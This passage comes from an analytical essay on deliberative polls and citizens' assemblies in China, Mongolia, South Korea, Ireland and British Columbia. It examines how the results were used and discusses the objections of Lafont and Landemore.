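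Some of these mechanisms have operated. Zeguo expanded its deliberations from construction projects to the whole budget, later included some migrants, and gave its deputies more to do. Elsewhere, officials who dismissed a citizens' jury on petitions as "too idealistic" in 2005 were allowing public forums on land seizures and demolition by the mid-2010s. But He and Warren know of no country that has become democratic this way, and in 2017 they expected the stabilizing path to prevail in the short term. Xi's government had tightened controls on dissidents and universities while instructing lower levels of government to develop "consultative democracy". The number of official documents about public hearings rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010, then levelled off and stood at 1,476 in 2016.

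Later events support their expectation that democratization would not come soon. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy capacity matters differently over time*, interviewed officials and others involved in Wenling. They find that political backing was crucial at the start but has since waned, and that accumulated technical and administrative skill keeps the process going in an increasingly constrained climate. This form of institutionalization does not lead to democracy, because the practice depends on administrators who know how to run it rather than on citizens who refuse to give it up.

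It is harder to show that deliberation has made the regime more stable. Most of China never had anything like Zeguo's poll, and one-party rule has survived there too. He and Warren cite places where citizens' juries reduced petitions, but add that some researchers think public deliberation may increase them. Frenkiel's fieldwork in Wenling and Chengdu suggests a more modest effect. The budget meetings included people who previously had no say, but these were mostly local notables and unusually active residents, who now act as intermediaries between officials and everyone else. This changes who has influence in a township but does not obviously strengthen or weaken the Party.

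### Macau, Uganda and Tanzania

Three other polls show how much depends on who commissions them. In Macau, a Chinese territory with its own laws and a partly elected legislature, the government commissioned a poll in 2011 on changing its press and broadcasting laws. Asked whether the territory should have an official press council, participants leaned towards letting the media regulate themselves. The government later proposed deleting the unused provisions for a council. Journalists had also opposed the council, so the poll was probably not the only reason.

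In 2014, a university network based at Makerere University organized Uganda's first deliberative polls with American aid money. Residents of two districts near Mount Elgon considered how to deal with landslides, floods and a growing population, including whether people should move away from dangerous slopes. The results served as advice to officials. In Tanzania, the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, led a national poll in 2015 on what to do with the country's natural gas. Because this poll was an experiment with random assignment, it is better evidence than Zeguo of how deliberation affects opinion, but its results did not bind the government.

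Opposition parties could legally operate in both African countries, though under pressure. Outside organizers there could raise questions that a government might have avoided, but they had no budget to commit. Zeguo's participants got twelve projects built because the people who controlled the money ran the poll, but this also let those people control the list of projects. None of these governments had a duty to repeat the exercise, whereas Mongolia later wrote deliberative polling into law.

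### Whether such opinion is considered

Where criticism is risky, participants may hide what they think. In Zeguo, officials watched the discussions, although Frenkiel notes that they could not take part. Participants gave their ratings confidentially, and the results suggest that they were not simply trying to please officials. Officials had promoted Wenchang Park as good for the town's image, and its second stage fell to last place. But ratings of a park would not show whether anyone kept quiet about, say, a corrupt contract because the party secretary was in the building.

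Even honest answers can fall short of considered opinion if nobody was free to challenge the information behind them. In the Australian poll, both referendum campaigns could correct the briefing booklet. Zeguo had no opposition party to ask why the list contained seventeen road-related projects, and no independent local newspaper to find out who owned the land beside them. Fishkin and Luskin's standard requires that every view with a significant following gets attention, but where people cannot organize around a view, it is hard to know whether it has a following. Comparing answers from before and after the deliberation cannot reveal an argument that nobody made. Any sponsor that chooses the options, whether a township, an electricity company or an AI company, has some of this power to keep arguments out, but critics of a company can usually publish their objections.

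How much this matters depends on the subject. Residents of Zeguo knew from daily life what untreated sewage was like, and nobody risked punishment for preferring a road. People can form a reasonably considered opinion on such a question without a free press, though they would form a better one with it. He and Warren say that good deliberation needs protection from coercion. Briefing booklets and trained moderators cannot provide that protection for a day on a question that people cannot safely discuss for the rest of the year, such as whether the Party should face competition.

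The best defence of the Zeguo poll is that an informed say over local spending is better than none. Without it, officials would have chosen the projects themselves, and Jiang's surprise suggests that they would have built more roads and treated less sewage. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that such polls could delay democracy by adding to the legitimacy of institutions that are not fully democratic. That risk is real but speculative, while the sewage works were a definite benefit to the people who lived there, and it seems wrong to ask them to go without in the hope of weakening the Party. But residents were asked to judge only the projects, so while their ratings are a good reason to build those twelve before the other eighteen, they are not evidence that residents, on reflection, approve of how the Party governs Zeguo.

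## Mongolia: deliberative polling written into constitutional law

In 2017 Mongolia became the first country to put deliberative polling into national law, and its parliament must now hold a deliberative poll before changing certain parts of the constitution. Observers disagree somewhat about how democratic the country is. Freedom House, an American monitoring organization, rated it "free" for 2024, while the Economist Intelligence Unit rated it a "flawed democracy", a category between full democracies and hybrid regimes.

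The election results help to explain both labels. Power has passed peacefully between the Mongolian People's Party (MPP) and the Democratic Party since 1990. But as the legal scholar Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu notes in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?*, the MPP won more than 80 percent of the seats in both 2016 and 2020 with about 46 percent of the vote. Amending the constitution takes three-quarters of parliament, which was then 57 of 76 members. The MPP had 65 after the 2016 election, so it could amend the constitution without votes from outside the party, although its leaders, unlike the officials in Zeguo, could be voted out at the next election.

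### From school heating to a national law

Mongolia held its first poll in December 2015, when 317 residents of the capital, Ulaanbaatar, spent two days rating and ranking 14 infrastructure projects. Support for eight of the projects changed significantly, and nearly all of them moved up or down the ranking. The city put all 14 into its action plan, so the poll determined only their order. Participants' final ranking, which the city followed, put better heating for schools first.

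Gombojav Zandanshatar, an MPP member of parliament, then proposed a national law. He had been foreign minister from 2009 to 2012 (Stanford News, 2017) and afterwards a visiting scholar at Stanford. Parliament passed his Law on Deliberative Polling on 9 February 2017 and on the same day added a polling requirement to an older law on amending the constitution.

The 2017 text of Mongolia's law on amending the constitution requires a deliberative poll before parliament can consider amendments to four provisions: Article 5(4) on the state's role in the economy, Article 20 on parliament as the highest organ of state power, Article 30(1) on the president as head of state, and Article 41(1) on the prime minister's leadership of the government. *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the requirement as covering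 any proposed amendment, but the number of members of parliament, for example, is in Article 21, which isn't on the list. The same law also includes Articles 20 and 30(1) among the provisions that nobody may amend, so it is unclear what a poll on them could lead to.

If participants support changing one of the four provisions, parliament must consider the change but does not have to adopt it. The amendment law does not require parliament to drop a change that participants oppose. According to *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the 2017 legislation also requires polls for certain local projects and some public space planning.

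A deliberative council runs each national poll. It draws up the questions, nominates experts and sends recommendations to parliament. Parliament appointed the first eight members by a resolution of 7 April 2017. They included a former foreign minister, the president of the chamber of commerce, a law professor, an adviser to a network of women's organizations and the head lama of the country's main monastery. Their backgrounds varied and they had reputations to protect, but the MPP's majority had chosen them.

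The resolution also set the agenda, with six topics and 14 proposals under them. Fishkin and Zandanshatar later wrote that the council had final authority over the process and its recommendations. That may be true of how the council ran the event, but parliament had already chosen the topics and proposals and given the council only three weeks to prepare.

### The poll of April 2017

The National Statistical Office drew 1,568 households at random and picked one adult in each. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, report that 1,515 of these adults completed the first interview. The office invited 785 of them, and 669 came to the Government Palace on 29 and 30 April. Many travelled for a full day by bus, often on unpaved roads, according to The Asia Foundation's *Deliberative Polling and the Future of Mongolia's Constitution* (2017).

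Multiplying the interview rate by the attendance rate gives about 82 percent, so self-selection is a fairly minor worry here, as it was in Zeguo. Picking one adult per household favours people in small households, so unless the statisticians corrected for this, Fishkin and Zandanshatar are not quite right that every adult had in effect an equal chance of selection.

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Four of the results matter most for what followed:

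| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Amendments of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% | Left out |
| Limit the president to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% | Adopted |
| Have parliament and local councils elect the president | 36% | 33% | Left out |
| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss ministers | 57% | 73% | Adopted |

The fall in support for a second chamber is one of the largest changes in any of the polls discussed so far, and the questionnaire results offer some idea of the reasons. After deliberation, agreement that a second chamber would provide effective oversight of the first fell from 70 to 38 percent. Agreement that the same parties would control both chambers rose from 43 to 59 percent, and agreement that the change would create too many politicians rose from 48 to 57 percent. These shifts are consistent with participants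 weighing arguments, but they are not conclusive, because someone who has turned against a proposal for any reason will probably start agreeing with criticisms of it.

Participants became less convinced that an indirectly elected president would stand above politics, with agreement falling from 55 percent before deliberation to 38 percent after. More than 80 percent thought at the outset that a directly elected president could better speak for everyone's interests, and deliberation did not significantly change that.

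Nine of the ten proposals with the most support at the end aimed to keep government honest and competent by protecting the civil service and the courts. Many of them had been popular from the start. The tenth concerned the prime minister's power over the cabinet.

### A dispute about balance

Two months after the event, Odonkhuu (2017), in *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, praised the idea but criticized how it was carried out. He objected that participants got the briefing booklet only on the day, and that it devoted five pages to a proposed State Control Organization but one or two to each of the other issues. The organization would have policed officials' conduct, somewhat like a body in Taiwan's constitution, and the booklet called it "the best model". He added that almost all the experts favoured writing a civil-service council into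 the constitution, and he quoted questions he considered leading.

Fishkin and Zandanshatar answered that two of the quoted questions were not in the questionnaire and that the third was balanced when read in full. They added that the 59-page booklet had a page for each of 18 proposals, with the main arguments for and against side by side. Their reply about the questions seems more convincing than the criticism, since anyone can check the published questionnaire. Their reply about timing is weaker. They wrote that virtually all participants got the booklet "either before the weekend or on arrival", but those who got it on arrival had no time to study it at home.

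They also cited participants' ratings of the process. About 79 percent found the briefing materials valuable, and nearly 83 percent valued the sessions with experts. Sixty-eight percent agreed that their moderator tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments, and 17 percent thought the moderator sometimes tried to influence the group. Such ratings can reveal a domineering moderator, but like the before-and-after answers in Zeguo, they can't reveal whether an argument was left out.

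Odonkhuu's more serious complaint was about how politicians used the answers. Participants agreed that the constitution should clarify how judges are appointed. The parliamentary working group that drafted the amendments, which had members from both the majority and the minority, took this as grounds for letting parliament choose Supreme Court judges instead of the president. It also treated general support for more accountable officials as support for the State Control Organization, although the council's own recommendations indicated that participants had learned about ways to improve accountability, not about founding a new constitutional body. Fishkin and Zandanshatar's reply addresses neither these inferences nor the objection that the MPP had chosen both the topics and the council. Even a perfectly balanced booklet would not have helped with either problem, because the MPP made its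 choices before the participants met and the working group drew its inferences afterward.

### What reached the constitution in 2019

Mongolia's parliament adopted the first constitutional amendments made with the help of deliberative polling on 14 November 2019, the date given in Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*. The president signed them on 26 November, and they took effect in May 2020. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab mistakenly dates the first such amendment to 2017, the year parliament passed the polling law and held the first national poll. Odonkhuu lists constitutional amendments in 2000, 2019, 2022 and 2023, but none in 2017. The FSI article wrongly describes the 2019 vote as a two-thirds vote, whereas the law requires three-quarters.

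The amendments came two and a half years after the poll. Odonkhuu (2020), in *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms*, reports that 327,375 citizens commented on the first draft. In response to these comments and expert criticism, the revised draft dropped the State Control Organization and parliament's power to choose Supreme Court judges, both of which the working group had read into the poll. In July 2019 President Khaltmaagiin Battulga proposed a rival draft that would have increased his own powers, and civil society groups campaigned against it. He later vetoed the MPP's plan to put the amendments to a referendum, so voters never ratified them.

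The final text matches the poll on three of the four proposals in the table. Parliament kept its single chamber and the direct election of the president, and neither parliament nor the president can now block the prime minister's choice of ministers. Parliament went against participants' preference on the fourth proposal by adopting a single six-year presidential term, support for which had fallen to 41 percent.

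Other proposals from parliament's list arrived in altered form:

- Participants had considered limiting members of parliament to a third of cabinet posts. The amendments allowed the prime minister and up to four other ministers to keep their seats.
- The list included taking away the president's rights to propose laws and to give the government directives. The amendments left the president's constitutional powers alone, but stopped parliament from adding to them by ordinary law.
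- The proposal to enlarge the council that selects judges became a fixed membership of ten, with judges electing half. The president lost the power to appoint its members.

Zandanshatar, by then speaker of parliament, wrote to Fishkin that most of the major changes "can be traced back to the key issues the citizens discussed". This gives the poll too much credit. Parliament adopted the single presidential term even though participants had discussed it and turned against it, so a change can be traced back to their discussion without reflecting their opinion. Several of the larger changes also don't correspond to any of the six topics of 2017, including the new principles for sharing income from natural resources, the rules on political parties' finances and the ban on changing election law within a year of an election.

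### A quick amendment in 2022

The limit on ministers in parliament lasted just over two years. On 15 August 2022 the Constitutional Court struck it down, although the court had previously held that it could review only how parliament passed an amendment, not its content. Lawyers and several framers of the 1992 constitution protested. Parliament accepted the ruling and formally deleted the limit ten days later. Prime Minister Luvsannamsrain Oyun-Erdene then enlarged his cabinet from 16 ministers to 20, of whom 14 were members of parliament.

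Parliament held no deliberative poll on this. Stanford counts the 2023 event as only the second national one, and ten days would not have been enough to organize another. Skipping the poll was probably lawful, because the limit was in Article 39, which is not one of the four provisions that require one. But the amendment law also forbids parliament to amend the constitution again on the same matter within eight years. On 24 August, the day before it deleted the limit, parliament changed that law to allow amendments that confirm a ruling of the court.

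This episode exposes a weakness in the polling requirement as well. Both safeguards are in an ordinary law, which a parliamentary majority can change in a day.

### The poll of 2023

In 2016 the court had held that proportional representation, in which parties win seats according to their share of the vote, violated the right to elect members of parliament directly. It reversed that judgment in a separate ruling in June 2022, which made it possible to change how Mongolians elect their parliament. In August parliament ordered the government to draft constitutional amendments on the number of its members and the electoral system.

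Parliament called a deliberative poll only after that. The resolution, which State Great Hural (2022) published in English, gives the poll's purpose as finding out the public's national priorities and does not mention the constitution. It also relies on a different section of the polling law than parliament used in 2017, and the duty to consider an amendment that participants support applies only to polls held under the section used in 2017. Legally, then, the 2023 poll seems to have been a general consultation. Since the coming amendment concerned Article 21, parliament may not have needed a poll.

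The new council had 11 members and wrote 57 questions. A parliamentary committee recommended cutting the number of questions, rewording some and adding one about replacing the whole constitution. The final list had 22 questions. The statistical office interviewed 1,570 people and chose 795 at random to deliberate in the State Palace on 14 and 15 February 2023.

Stanford FSI reports that, at the end, 82 percent supported a larger parliament and 71 percent supported a mixed electoral system, in which districts elect some members and party lists the rest. It calls these results "a clear basis for the amendment". The percentages exclude participants who had no opinion for or against. If a fifth of participants had no opinion on the mixed system, for example, the 71 percent who supported it would be 57 percent of the whole sample.

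Odonkhuu disputes what the first figure means. He says participants supported strengthening parliament's capacity to represent citizens, and the authorities interpreted this as a wish for more members. Someone who supported that aim might equally have wanted more women and young people in parliament, less money in politics, or votes for Mongolians abroad. Stanford's own summary combines the two ideas, describing a proposal to enlarge parliament in order to increase its capacity to represent the public. If the question combined them too, it measured support for better representation and for a larger parliament at once. The second was less obviously popular than the first, since the 2017 participants had ended up more worried about having too many politicians.

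Odonkhuu also reports that most participants in 2023 opposed frequent amendments. They wanted parliament to carry out the 2019 amendments first, and it had not yet passed 15 of the 30 laws this required. Parliament amended the constitution again three and a half months later.

The government's first draft, published that April, would have doubled parliament from 76 members to 152. It would also have repealed a 2019 rule that a new party needs the support of one percent of voters, made the Constitutional Court more independent, and let individuals complain to the court when the state violated their rights. The government then dropped everything except the changes to the size of parliament and the electoral system. Oyun-Erdene said that the public had not debated the clauses on the court enough. Odonkhuu objects that the court is among the most researched subjects in Mongolian law and that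 similar clauses had been in the 2019 draft. The rule on new parties survived because of the eight-year ban on amending the same matter twice, which parliament had found a way around the previous August.

After more public meetings, parliament settled on 126 members, with 78 elected in districts and 48 by proportional representation. The Democratic Party had asked for both the total and the split. On 31 May 2023, 66 of the 68 members present voted in favour.

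### Whether the requirement constrained the ruling party

The best evidence that it did concerns the election of the president. In 2017 the MPP mostly favoured indirect election and had the votes to impose it. Participants rejected the idea, and the party left it out of the draft. When the Democratic Party took up indirect election in 2019, negotiators from both parties turned it down.

But only 36 percent of the sample had supported indirect election before the weekend began. An ordinary survey would have shown the MPP just as clearly that the proposal was unpopular, and a party facing elections has its own reasons not to abolish a popular vote. Deliberation did turn opinion against the second chamber, which the sample had favoured beforehand. But that proposal belonged mainly to the Democratic Party, which held nine seats, so the MPP gave up little by dropping it. Deliberation also reversed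 opinion on the single presidential term, but parliament followed the raw opinion instead. None of the three cases shows the ruling party giving up something it wanted because deliberation had changed the public's mind.

The MPP did show restraint in other ways. It spent more than two years negotiating amendments that it could have passed alone, and in 2023 Oyun-Erdene promised to withdraw the government's draft if the other parties opposed it. The polls may have encouraged this restraint. In 2017 Odonkhuu warned that the process might merely legitimize the dominance of those pushing for reform. By 2020, however, he thought that public participation had made the amendments more legitimate and might become a political convention. In 2023 he worried that frequent amendment might become a convention instead.

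The record supports the claim that the law ensured politicians, and anyone watching the live broadcasts of the expert sessions, could find out what a well-drawn sample thought after two days of discussion. Politicians remained free to choose which of the sample's opinions to act on. Stanford and Zandanshatar make much larger claims. Zandanshatar credits the two polls with "fostering peace" among Mongolians, and Fishkin says that the country has twice successfully used the method to amend its constitution. Both men have a stake in the method's success, and Zandanshatar presided over the parliament that adopted the amendments of 2019 and 2023.

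### Zandanshatar's fall and the law's survival

Zandanshatar became prime minister in June 2025. Parliament tried to remove him four months later, but the Constitutional Court rejected the attempt, according to The Standard's *Mongolian PM resigns after months of upheaval*. He resigned on 27 March 2026 amid infighting in the MPP and a boycott of parliament by the Democratic Party. The Associated Press's *Mongolia’s prime minister resigns following tensions within the ruling party* (2026) mentions months of corruption allegations against his justice minister, though not against Zandanshatar himself. His successor, Nyam-Osor Uchral, was the third prime minister in under 12 months (Daily Tribune, *Mongolia appoints third prime minister in under 12 months*, 2026). The 2019 amendments were meant to make governments last longer, but they have evidently not done so yet.

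On the day he resigned, interviewers began the first stage of another national deliberative poll, which his government had ordered on the National Wealth Fund, particularly how to divide mining income between present spending and future generations. The news site CentralAsia reported a planned sample of 1,570 and a second stage in the State Palace on 11 and 12 April. The poll did not concern the constitution, so politicians were still using the method even when no constitutional amendment required it. Still, in *Legal framework for citizen participation*, Badnaa (2025) judges that citizens' participation in Mongolian law-making remains "largely formalistic" because the mechanisms for taking their input into account are weak.

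Reform proposals in early 2026 included an ordinary bill from President Ukhnaa Khurelsukh, which CentralAsia described as a way to implement an existing constitutional provision on recalling members of parliament. Khurelsukh then resigned. His accusers claimed that he had benefited from a government railway project while prime minister, ABC News reported in *Mongolia's lawmakers accept president's resignation following corruption accusations* (2026). He called the accusations defamatory and said he was stepping down to clear his name. In December a parliamentary committee considered holding an early presidential election on 25 February 2027, according to Qazinform's *Mongolia to hold extraordinary presidential election* (2026). Voters would elect the next president directly, as the 2017 participants wanted, but presumably for a single six-year term, which most participants had not supported.

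## Korea, Ireland and British Columbia: whether a small panel can speak for everyone

Mongolian law requires deliberative polls, but parliament can disregard the results. In 2017 the South Korean government promised to follow a panel's decision. In Ireland and the Canadian province of British Columbia, panels' recommendations went to referendums, so the wider electorate made the final decision. Irish voters agreed with their panel on abortion. Most voters in British Columbia agreed with their panel on electoral reform, but the majority was smaller than the government had required.

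### Two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after pledging to phase out nuclear power and cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction on the south-east coast. According to Participedia, construction was 28.8 percent complete and had cost 1.4 billion dollars. Moon suspended the work and put the question to a deliberative poll. The result was legally only a recommendation, but *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that the government promised to follow it.

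A nine-member committee ran the poll. Its interviewers telephoned 20,006 people, of whom 5,981 said they were willing to take part. From these the committee drew 500 to match the larger survey by sex, age and initial opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. Participedia calls this 94 percent participation, but those 500 had already volunteered, and 70 percent of the people interviewed had not. Matching on initial opinion is still an improvement on the earlier polls. It prevents a panel from starting out more supportive of nuclear power than the country is, but the panel's members could still be easier to persuade than other people.

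Participants prepared for a month. Each side wrote one chapter of the 70-page sourcebook for participants, and the committee reversed the order of the two chapters in a random half of the copies. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. In October the panel met for three days, with hour-long discussions in groups of nine or ten. Many participants found the discussions too short. An hour gives ten people six minutes each, and the groups spent part of that hour agreeing on questions for the two sides.

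| | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Third survey, before the three days | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| Fourth survey, after the three days | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| Fourth survey, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

The first three figures in the last column come from *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which uses the poll as a benchmark for language models. The rest of the table follows the committee's report. Kim and colleagues report about 130 undecided people before the three days and 13 afterwards, while the committee's percentages imply 116 and 16.

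*Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported a result of 59.5 percent to 40.5. The first figure is slightly higher than the 59.2 percent above because the committee's final questionnaire asked for a position twice, and participants could not reserve judgement the second time. If nobody else changed sides, the last undecided people split about two to one in favour of resuming, which raised the overall share.

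Support for resuming rose by more than 20 points over the process, but support for halting also rose, by almost 12, and the balance between the two sides hardly changed. Dropping the undecided from the telephone survey would have given a figure within three points of the final result. But nobody could have known that beforehand, because more than a third of the panel had no position and could have decided the result either way. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, reports that most of the initially undecided ended up in favour of resuming. The committee stated a margin of error of 3.6 points, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, which is far too small to put the majority in doubt.

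On a broader question, 53.2 percent of the panel wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power and 35.5 percent wanted to keep it at the same level. Japanese media reported that the public had rejected Moon's phase-out. Isozaki infers instead that participants wanted less nuclear power but thought renewable energy could not replace it immediately, so they chose to finish the partly built reactors. This fits the panel's answers to both questions, but it is her interpretation of the percentages, not a reason the panel gave.

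Moon accepted the result within days. He let construction resume and said the government would approve no further reactors. The decision to resume construction has lasted, but the panel's longer-term preference lost government support when Yoon Suk-yeol, who succeeded Moon in 2022, abandoned the phase-out.

The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticized the organizers for allowing too little time and neglecting people who lived near the plant. The second problem follows from sampling in proportion to population, which treats citizens equally regardless of how much they have at stake. Ulsan, where the reactors stand, has about 2 percent of the country's population, so it would get around ten places on a panel of 471.

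### Ireland's vote on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which gave a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of a judge and 99 members of the public, whom a polling company recruited to match the census by age, sex, region and social class. Members spent five weekends on abortion, their first subject, and voted by secret ballot in April 2017. Of those voting, 87 percent opposed keeping the amendment in full, and 64 percent said abortion should be lawful for any reason, though most of them wanted a time limit.

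A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations and backed a somewhat narrower version, with abortion on request up to twelve weeks. The government published an outline of the law it intended to pass and called a referendum on removing the amendment. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent voted to remove it, on a turnout of 64 percent.

The assembly's 64 percent and the public's 66.4 percent come from votes on different questions, so their closeness does not show that the panel predicted the country's opinion. Members were voting on the content of a future law, while the public was voting on whether parliament could make such a law. The closer comparison is with the 87 percent of members who opposed keeping the amendment in full, which makes the panel about 20 points more liberal than the voters. In practice, this gap mattered less than the fact that both had clear majorities on the same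 side.

The assembly probably did not persuade many voters. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters said they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. The assembly probably influenced politicians more. They had avoided the subject for decades, and the assembly gave them evidence that ordinary people who studied it would accept a much more liberal law than most parties had dared to propose.

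Irish voters do not always follow such panels. An earlier body, the Constitutional Convention, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. Seventy-nine percent of its members supported same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters agreed in 2015. On the same day, 73 percent of voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the convention had narrowly supported. In March 2024, 67.7 percent of voters rejected an amendment on family and 73.9 percent rejected one on care. Another citizens' assembly had recommended changes to those articles, but the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the care vote does not show what the public thought of the assembly's proposal.

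### British Columbia's two referendums

British Columbia's assembly met through most of 2004 to consider how the province elects its legislature. It had a chair and 160 other members: a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, and two Indigenous members. They studied electoral systems, held public hearings and then voted 146 to 7 for a form of the single transferable vote. In this system, voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, and parties win seats roughly in proportion to their support.

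The government had promised a referendum in which the reform would need 60 percent of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60 percent of districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7 percent of the vote, so it failed. Four years earlier, almost the same share of the vote, 57.6 percent, had given the governing party 77 of the 79 seats. When the government put the proposal to voters again in 2009, support fell to 39.1 percent.

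| | Panel | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea, 2017** | 59.5% for resuming construction | No vote | Construction resumed |
| **Ireland, 2017–18** | 87% against keeping the amendment in full | 66.4% for removing it | Amendment removed |
| **British Columbia, 2004–05** | 95% for the new electoral system | 57.7% for it | Old system kept |

Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues interviewed voters during the 2005 campaign. Many knew little about the proposed system, and people who knew that ordinary citizens had designed it were more inclined to support it. Some voters relied on the assembly's judgement because they had not formed their own. That may partly explain why support was so fragile. By 2009, memories of the assembly had faded, and both campaigns had public money to argue about the system itself. Support was lower in Ontario, where the assembly voted 94 to 8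 for a different proportional system in 2007 but only 37 percent of voters agreed.

These gaps between panel and public may have arisen because months of study changed people's minds, or because the people willing to spend a year of weekends on electoral systems already disliked the existing one. The 60 percent threshold is a separate difficulty. Supermajority requirements for changing basic rules are common and can be justified, but this one allowed the 42 percent who preferred the old system to overrule both the assembly and the other 58 percent of voters.

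### Lafont's objection

Should a government follow a panel when the public has had no vote, as in South Korea? The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that a democracy should not ask this of its citizens. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who have to obey a law should be able to endorse it on reflection, and to contest it if they cannot.
2. A panel chosen by lot can claim to speak for the public because it resembles the public when it first meets.
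3. Its members then study and discuss the issue. If this changes their opinions, the panel no longer thinks as the public does. If it changes nothing, an ordinary survey would have been enough.
4. A government that acts on the changed opinions is therefore asking everyone else to accept a view they may not share.
5. The others cannot check whether they would have reached that view themselves. They did not choose the panel's members and cannot remove them.

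Lafont calls acceptance on these terms blind deference. People often have good reasons to defer to others. A voter who backs a party usually has some reason to think it shares her values, so she can expect it to decide roughly as she would if she had time to study the question. She can also vote it out. She has no such reason to expect a panel of strangers to decide as she would, and she can't vote it out.

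Even if the panel shows what the public would think under good conditions, as Fishkin claims, it does not show what any particular citizen would think. Someone who opposed the Shin-Kori reactors in August 2017 learned in October that about 60 percent of the panel wanted to finish them, but she had no way of knowing whether she would have agreed after attending the deliberative weekend. She might have changed her mind if she opposed the reactors because of a mistake about costs, but she might well have kept her view if she was unwilling to impose any risk of an accident on people nearby.

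Organizers could reduce this problem by publishing how participants' views changed, broken down by their initial opinion, and why. If nine in ten of the panel's initial opponents had changed sides after learning one fact, an opponent outside the panel would have good reason to look into that fact. But the committee released individual records only for the first survey, as Jang and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot trace such changes in detail. Even a full breakdown would only give an outside opponent a reason to reconsider her view, without obliging her to obey the panel's decision.

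The argument is weakest where it treats deference as all or nothing. South Koreans could not remove the panel, but they could vote out the politicians who had chosen to follow it, and in 2022 they elected a president who reversed the phase-out. They kept some control over nuclear policy, though not over two reactors that were by then much nearer completion. People can also have several reasons to accept a law. They might accept a panel's role because an elected parliament created it, the evidence was public and a later vote could undo the result, even if they disagree with the panel.

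Lafont would keep mini-publics but have them address the public, for example by contesting a majority's decision, warning that public opinion rests on a misunderstanding, or raising a question before politicians take it up. The panels would then have to persuade the rest of the population. In her view, improving the opinions of 471 people does nothing for democracy if everyone else's opinions stay the same.

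### Advice with reasons attached

Fishkin accepts that most people will not have thought the issue through as the panel has. He replies that the panel's conclusions carry a "recommending force", because representative people reached them under good conditions and others can examine the considerations that moved them. On this view a deliberative poll is advice that officials and voters are free to reject, as Australians did in 1999.

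This is a good answer in the Irish case. The assembly's recommendations, the testimony and the videos of expert sessions were all public for a year before the vote, and people who disagreed had a full campaign to say so. Oregon has a more direct version, the Citizens' Initiative Review. About two dozen citizens spend several days studying a ballot measure, and the state mails their one-page statement of findings to every voter. In 2010 the panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3. In a survey experiment, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than people who did not. The measure still passed with about 57 percent, presumably in part because many voters never read the statement.

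The reply works less well for South Korea, for two reasons. First, the government had promised to follow the panel's advice, which turned the advice into a decision, and the public had no later opportunity to weigh the panel's reasons for itself. Second, a deliberative poll produces percentages rather than reasons, so it gives outsiders less to examine than an assembly that writes a report. Participants rated the importance of safety at 6.7 out of 7, above the stability of supply and the environment, but that does not explain why most of them voted to build, and Isozaki had to infer the reason.

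*Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion article in the Korea JoongAng Daily, defends the panel differently. It argues that the decision whether to finish the reactors depended partly on values, and that experts deciding alone would have had to choose whose values to apply. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to experts, but it does not by itself favour a panel over a referendum or an elected parliament, which can also reflect the public's values.

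### Representatives chosen by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends a much larger role for such panels. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that people chosen by lot are democratic representatives in their own right. Elections tend to select the wealthy, well connected and confident, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. She says Lafont's complaint also applies to elected government. Voters cannot follow most of what their elected representatives do, and they obey thousands of laws they have never read, written by people they did not vote for.

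Landemore would give a panel power only with safeguards. The public would first have to approve the system, membership would rotate, proceedings would be open, and citizens could force a referendum on a decision they disliked. The referendum option largely answers Lafont's objection, because people who do not call for a vote have at least had the chance to.

Her comparison with elections partly succeeds, since it shows that ordinary representative government also involves a great deal of deference. But a politician who wants another term has to think about how voters will react, including voters who pay no attention until something goes wrong. This pressure keeps politicians responsive, and a citizen chosen by lot to serve once doesn't face it, though she is also free of the pressures that corrupt politicians.

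An equal chance of power is also a very small chance. South Korea had about 42 million voters in 2017, so an adult's chance of being among the 500 was about 1 in 85,000. If the country held ten such polls a year for fifty years, the average adult would still have only about a 0.6 percent chance of ever being chosen. Since even a fair lottery leaves out nearly everyone, the case for obeying the panel has to rest on something else, such as the quality of its decisions or the public's power to overrule them.

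### Who convenes the panel

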